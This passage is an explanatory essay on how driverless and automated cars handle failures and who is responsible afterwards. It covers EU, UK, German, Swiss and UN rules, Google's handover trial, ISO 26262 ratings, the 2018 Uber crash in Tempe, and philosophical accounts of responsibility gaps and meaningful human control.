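| Warn other traffic | Automatic signals, such as hazard lights |
| Look around and check on passengers | Cameras inside and outside the vehicle |
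| Talk to passengers | An audiovisual link to the remote operator |
| Let people out | Doors or an emergency exit that passengers can open, and remote opening of powered doors |
| Tell investigators what happened | A record of 17 kinds of event, including requests to a remote operator and the replies |

The requirements for cameras, an audiovisual link and remote door control apply only if the maker's safety concept includes a remote operator. Without one, the car itself or an operator on board would have to confirm that the cause of a stop was gone.

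The maker may also remove the steering wheel, because once nobody has a duty to use it, it adds cost and a panicking passenger could grab it. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules amended about 90 existing regulations so that they also work for automated vehicles, including those without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FADS task force, which checks whether existing rules suit automated vehicles, had proposed relaxing the requirements for manual braking and steering controls in some vehicle categories.

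But a steering wheel is useful when the automation can't get the car out of the way, as when the Austin police officer moved a Waymo after the shooting. Without one, the company needs another way to move the car. EU rules allow a handheld remote control for this if the operator stays within 10 metres and can see the vehicle, and the vehicle goes no faster than 6 km/h.

### Why Google gave up on handovers

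Google's self-driving project at first planned to rely on drivers. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published before the project became a separate company, Waymo, describes a trial that changed the plan. In the fall of 2012, Google employees from outside the team began using automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They merged themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay constant attention and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them.

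The volunteers liked the system and soon stopped watching the road. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that videos of the tests also showed people napping and putting on makeup. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had seen automated highway driving, with an alert to call the driver back in difficult situations, as a quick way to get on the market. The company dropped the idea a couple of days after a volunteer fell asleep.

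Google had considered features that would keep drivers engaged. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and one done for NHTSA in which some took up to 17 seconds. Google also wanted to serve people who can't drive, so the trial was not its only reason for making the system fully responsible.

Google didn't publish how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, and by 2015 it had an interest in showing that handovers don't work. The volunteers were also supposed to watch continuously, so their behavior is good evidence that people are bad at supervising, but it doesn't show how well someone who is allowed to look away would respond to an alert. Krafcik's conclusion about responding to alerts is a reasonable inference, since a sleeping driver is unlikely to take over quickly, but a maker could also address that problem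 with a camera that detects sleep. BMW and Mercedes-Benz later gave up their own systems with a driver on call, though apparently not because of failed takeovers.

Google's designs soon reflected the decision. In 2014 it presented a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's later minivans had a steering wheel, but in 2017 their passengers' only driving controls were a button to start the ride and a button to ask the car to pull over.

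### Rating a fault when nobody is driving

Engineers have a standard way to account for a driver's help when they design a car's safety. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, they rate each hazardous failure by its *severity*, by *exposure* (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and by *controllability* (how likely people are to avoid the harm). The ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved, on a scale from A to D, where D is the strictest. Adding the three class numbers gives the same results as the standard's table. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

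Take a failure that could kill someone (severity 3) in a situation that arises on almost every trip (exposure 4). If at least 99% of drivers could cope with it, its controllability is class 1:

*3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so level B*

If fewer than 90% could cope, its controllability is class 3:

*3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so level D*

A driverless car has no driver to handle a failure, so the cautious choice is class 3. The same failure then moves from level B to level D.

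Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless truck company Torc Robotics, propose that such a car should earn this credit from its own fallback. They call the measure *transferability* and divide it into four classes, from T0 (the car carries on without interruption) to T3 (it has no workable fallback). A company that claims a class must state which fault and driving conditions the claim covers, and base the claim on the lower end of the confidence interval for success rather than the average.

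Meeting that rule takes many tests. Suppose a team triggers the same fault 100 times and the car reaches an acceptable stop every time. The true failure rate could still be 3%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials, so the team can claim a success rate of only 97%. To claim the 99% that ISO 26262 expects of drivers in class 1, it would need about 300 successes in a row. It would then have to repeat the tests for other faults and conditions. Shinde and colleagues do not specify a threshold for each class.

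The classes also measure the gap between the fallback a car is designed for and the one it can achieve. A company might claim T1, a reliable but reduced fallback, for its car. But where parked vehicles often block the shoulder, tests may support only T2, in which the car might have to stop in its lane. If the gap is one class, the company has to qualify its claim, test more or keep the car off such roads. If the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid on those roads unless the company changes the car or its operational design domain.

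The second part of the proposal rates how well other road users can anticipate the car, on the grounds that safety now depends more on them. This is a smaller change than Shinde and colleagues make it seem by presenting controllability as purely a matter of the driver's reactions. The 2018 edition of the standard refers to "the persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the car.

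A more serious difficulty is that ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own. Otherwise, they could use the existence of a fallback to justify building that same fallback to a lower standard. If a strong fallback lowered a failure from level D to level B, and the maker then developed the fallback only to level B, it might no longer be good enough to justify the lower rating. It would be safer to keep the rating at D and use the T classes to test whether the finished car is good enough. Shinde and colleagues describe their measures as supplements for standards bodies to consider, not as replacements for the standard's existing process.

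### Who must act under the law

Laws on automated cars differ in whom they expect to act after a failure, and this affects what the maker or operator has to provide:

| Rules | Who must act after a failure | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK, with a user-in-charge | The car until the transition period ends, then the user-in-charge | A warning people notice, usable controls and a response if nobody takes over |
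| UK, without a user-in-charge | The car, overseen by a licensed operator | A fallback that needs no occupant, and staff to oversee it |
| Germany | The car, then a technical supervisor | A secure radio link, remote shutdown and software that proposes maneuvers |
| Switzerland | The car, then an operator, or a driver on site if the car can't move itself | Controls that work at the roadside and someone near enough to use them |
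| EU type approval | The car, then any on-board or remote operator, who may not drive | Self-checks, plus cameras and a call link if there is a remote operator |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A fallback user or the car, depending on the feature | A check that the user is ready, or a fallback that needs no user |

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a *user-in-charge* is someone in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so because a self-driving feature is engaged. A government statement to the UK Parliament describes a *transition demand* as a time-bound demand for this person to take control. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the second part of the Act, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. This immunity covers things like signals and lights but not the person's own condition, so it doesn't protect a user-in-charge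 who is drunk.

The immunity ends when the transition period does, whether or not the person has taken over. The slowest participant in the Department for Transport's experiment needed 24.4 seconds, so with a 10-second transition period, this person could have been responsible for the driving for more than 14 seconds before touching the controls. The length of the period therefore determines who is to blame as well as how long the car must keep driving. The Act gives the person more protection from mistakes the car has already made. If the car swerves just before the person takes over, that person is liable for the result only if their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

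Every authorized car in Britain must have an *authorised self-driving entity* responsible for how it drives. The law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a car without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The detailed duties of these operators are still undecided. The section that defines the user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act passed in May 2024, and the government sought evidence on transition demands and operator licensing in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. In June 2026 the government was still consulting on the safety principles for authorizing cars. The rules on permits for automated passenger services, however, took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026).

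Germany's 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act went further by requiring a human *technical supervisor* who can shut the car down and approve maneuvers it proposes. The car must have a stable and secure radio link to this person, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the link breaks. This prevents a car from driving without oversight, but one network failure could stop every such car in the area, much as reportedly happened in Wuhan.

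Under the EU regulation, an operator can request that a stopped car drive itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whichever of its systems still work. At that speed, the 20-metre move to the motorway shoulder would take 12 seconds. The United States relies mainly on voluntary self-assessment by manufacturers, as Kröger and Brettin point out, so it has no direct federal equivalent of these roles.

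Under Switzerland's on-site driver rule, a company can't rely on remote driving to clear a street, so it needs enough crews to reach every part of its service area. But losing the remote connection matters less while the car is being moved, because the person moving it can see the road.

The EU also allows *dual-mode* vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can travel at normal speed under manual control. They may switch between manual and automated driving only while stationary. This avoids the handovers in motion that Google worried about, so the car needs no takeover request or time budget, but it must be able to stop on its own after any failure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets detailed requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. After such a car enters a minimal risk condition, a driver may switch it to manual and drive it away. The amendment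 also prepares for unlimited sales of these cars, whereas the small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

### The unfinished UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 is meant to let countries recognize one another's approvals of automated driving systems. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries to adopt through their own laws. Regulation No. 185 can take effect around the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had reported in June 2026 that the new rules should enter into force in about a month.

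The UN rules divide automated features into ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which doesn't. AUTOCRYPT explains that an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", roughly the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. A maker therefore can't entirely avoid the cost of an automatic fallback by relying on a user.

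According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits systems that work in different ways, but it requires regulators to judge arguments rather than inspect a list of parts. Regulators were still debating some of the basics in April, when SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting draft guidance that suggested ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for where they stop. Under SAE's wording, a car that leaves its operational design domain would have to aim for a safe and legal stopping place whether or not it has a fallback user.

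GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes working papers from October that contain several proposals for the handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want warnings to become stronger if the person doesn't respond. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person drove unsafely. It would also suspend any entertainment it provides as soon as the handover began. This wouldn't have stopped the Tetris game that distracted so many people in the British simulator, because they played it on a handheld device.

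The rules for remote help need even more work. The draft regulation mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In another of the October papers, the UK suggested possible new requirements for how a car should perform when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. Waymo's cars had that problem during San Francisco's blackout.

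### Can responsibility disappear?

These laws assume there is always somebody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually blame people for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and could have acted differently. But the makers of a machine that learns from experience can't fully predict what it will do, and its users can't control it closely enough to prevent a mistake. So neither seems to deserve blame, and the machine can't take it either. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

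The argument is most convincing for mistakes that more care could not have prevented, but few of the failures in this field are like that. Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, and Waymo decided how many people would answer questions from its cars. Even when makers can't foresee a particular mistake, they usually know their cars will make some, and they can be careful or careless about that risk.

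The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that people would blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over what happened may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447. In Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*, the law professor Ryan Calo describes a much older case, from the 1940s, in which a court held a military pilot responsible for failing to monitor an autopilot before a collision.

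### The operator in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and roughly 110 metres away. Its software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it didn't correctly predict her path.

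The system detected that it was about to hit her 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking, and not to brake hard if that could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Because a person was the fallback, Uber could leave out automatic braking that a driverless car would have needed. But it didn't provide the warning and time that a person on call needs to take over, so safety depended on Vasquez watching the road continuously. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

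The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

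The legal outcome fits Elish's description well, but the case isn't a pure example because Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She had working brakes, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had good reason to expect that she might stop watching, since Google had published its experience with inattentive volunteers more than two years earlier. Uber also chose the warning, the braking rules and the size of the crew, none of which Vasquez could change.

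After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put two people in each car. It could have made all three changes earlier if it had planned for an operator who looked away.

### What would count as human control?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for the kind of control that makes it fair to hold people responsible. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

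Neither condition requires a human driver. Uber's car had a person at the wheel and still failed to track the most obvious reason to brake. A driverless taxi might satisfy both conditions if it responds properly to pedestrians and if an engineer who understands its limits has the authority to take the fleet off the road. Adding a remote agent to approve its decisions wouldn't help much if the agent has a poor view of the scene and two seconds to answer. By this account, a company should often spend money on a better fallback and clearer lines of responsibility before adding more approvals.

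The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars responded to the company's wish to avoid mistakes at dark junctions, but not to the ambulance crew's need to get past. The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a car must respond to the right reasons, so engineers would need something like Shinde and colleagues' success rates to test it.

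### If only people can be responsible

Some would object to calling a car "fully responsible" because a machine can't pay compensation, regret what it did or go to prison. They would say that only its maker, operator or some other person can be responsible, which seems right for today's cars. The system can perform the whole task, including the fallback, but somebody else has to answer for the result. The law can close part of Matthias's gap by making a company compensate the victim even when nobody was at fault, though there may still be nobody to blame.

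Who pays for crashes affects whether a carmaker installs safety equipment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second steering motor costs $500 per car and prevents one $10 million crash for every 10,000 cars. The motor saves an average of $1,000 per car, so it is worth installing. But if drivers and their insurers pay for crashes after failed takeovers, the maker pays the $500 and gets none of the saving. Customers or regulators might demand the motor anyway, but the maker has more reason to install it if the maker also pays for the crashes.

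Somebody also has to remain responsible for as long as the cars are in use. If the maker of a driverless car goes bankrupt, there may be nobody to update its software, answer its requests or fetch it from a tunnel, whereas a driver can still take an ordinary car to a garage. The UK scheme addresses part of this problem by requiring each authorized car to have a named responsible entity, listed on a public register. That entity may still be unable to pay for a recovery crew, so regulators might also need to ask it to keep money in reserve.

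The remote operator could become the next moral crumple zone. Kröger and Brettin see limits to handing a dilemma back to a person to make up for a sophisticated technical system's inadequacies. An operator may have to support several vehicles with incomplete data, after a long period with little to do. If the operator approves a maneuver and the car hits somebody, the log will record the approval. The EU's list of recorded events covers the system's request and the operator's input, but not the pictures on the operator's screen. Without those pictures, investigators would find it hard to tell whether the operator was careless or could not have seen the danger.
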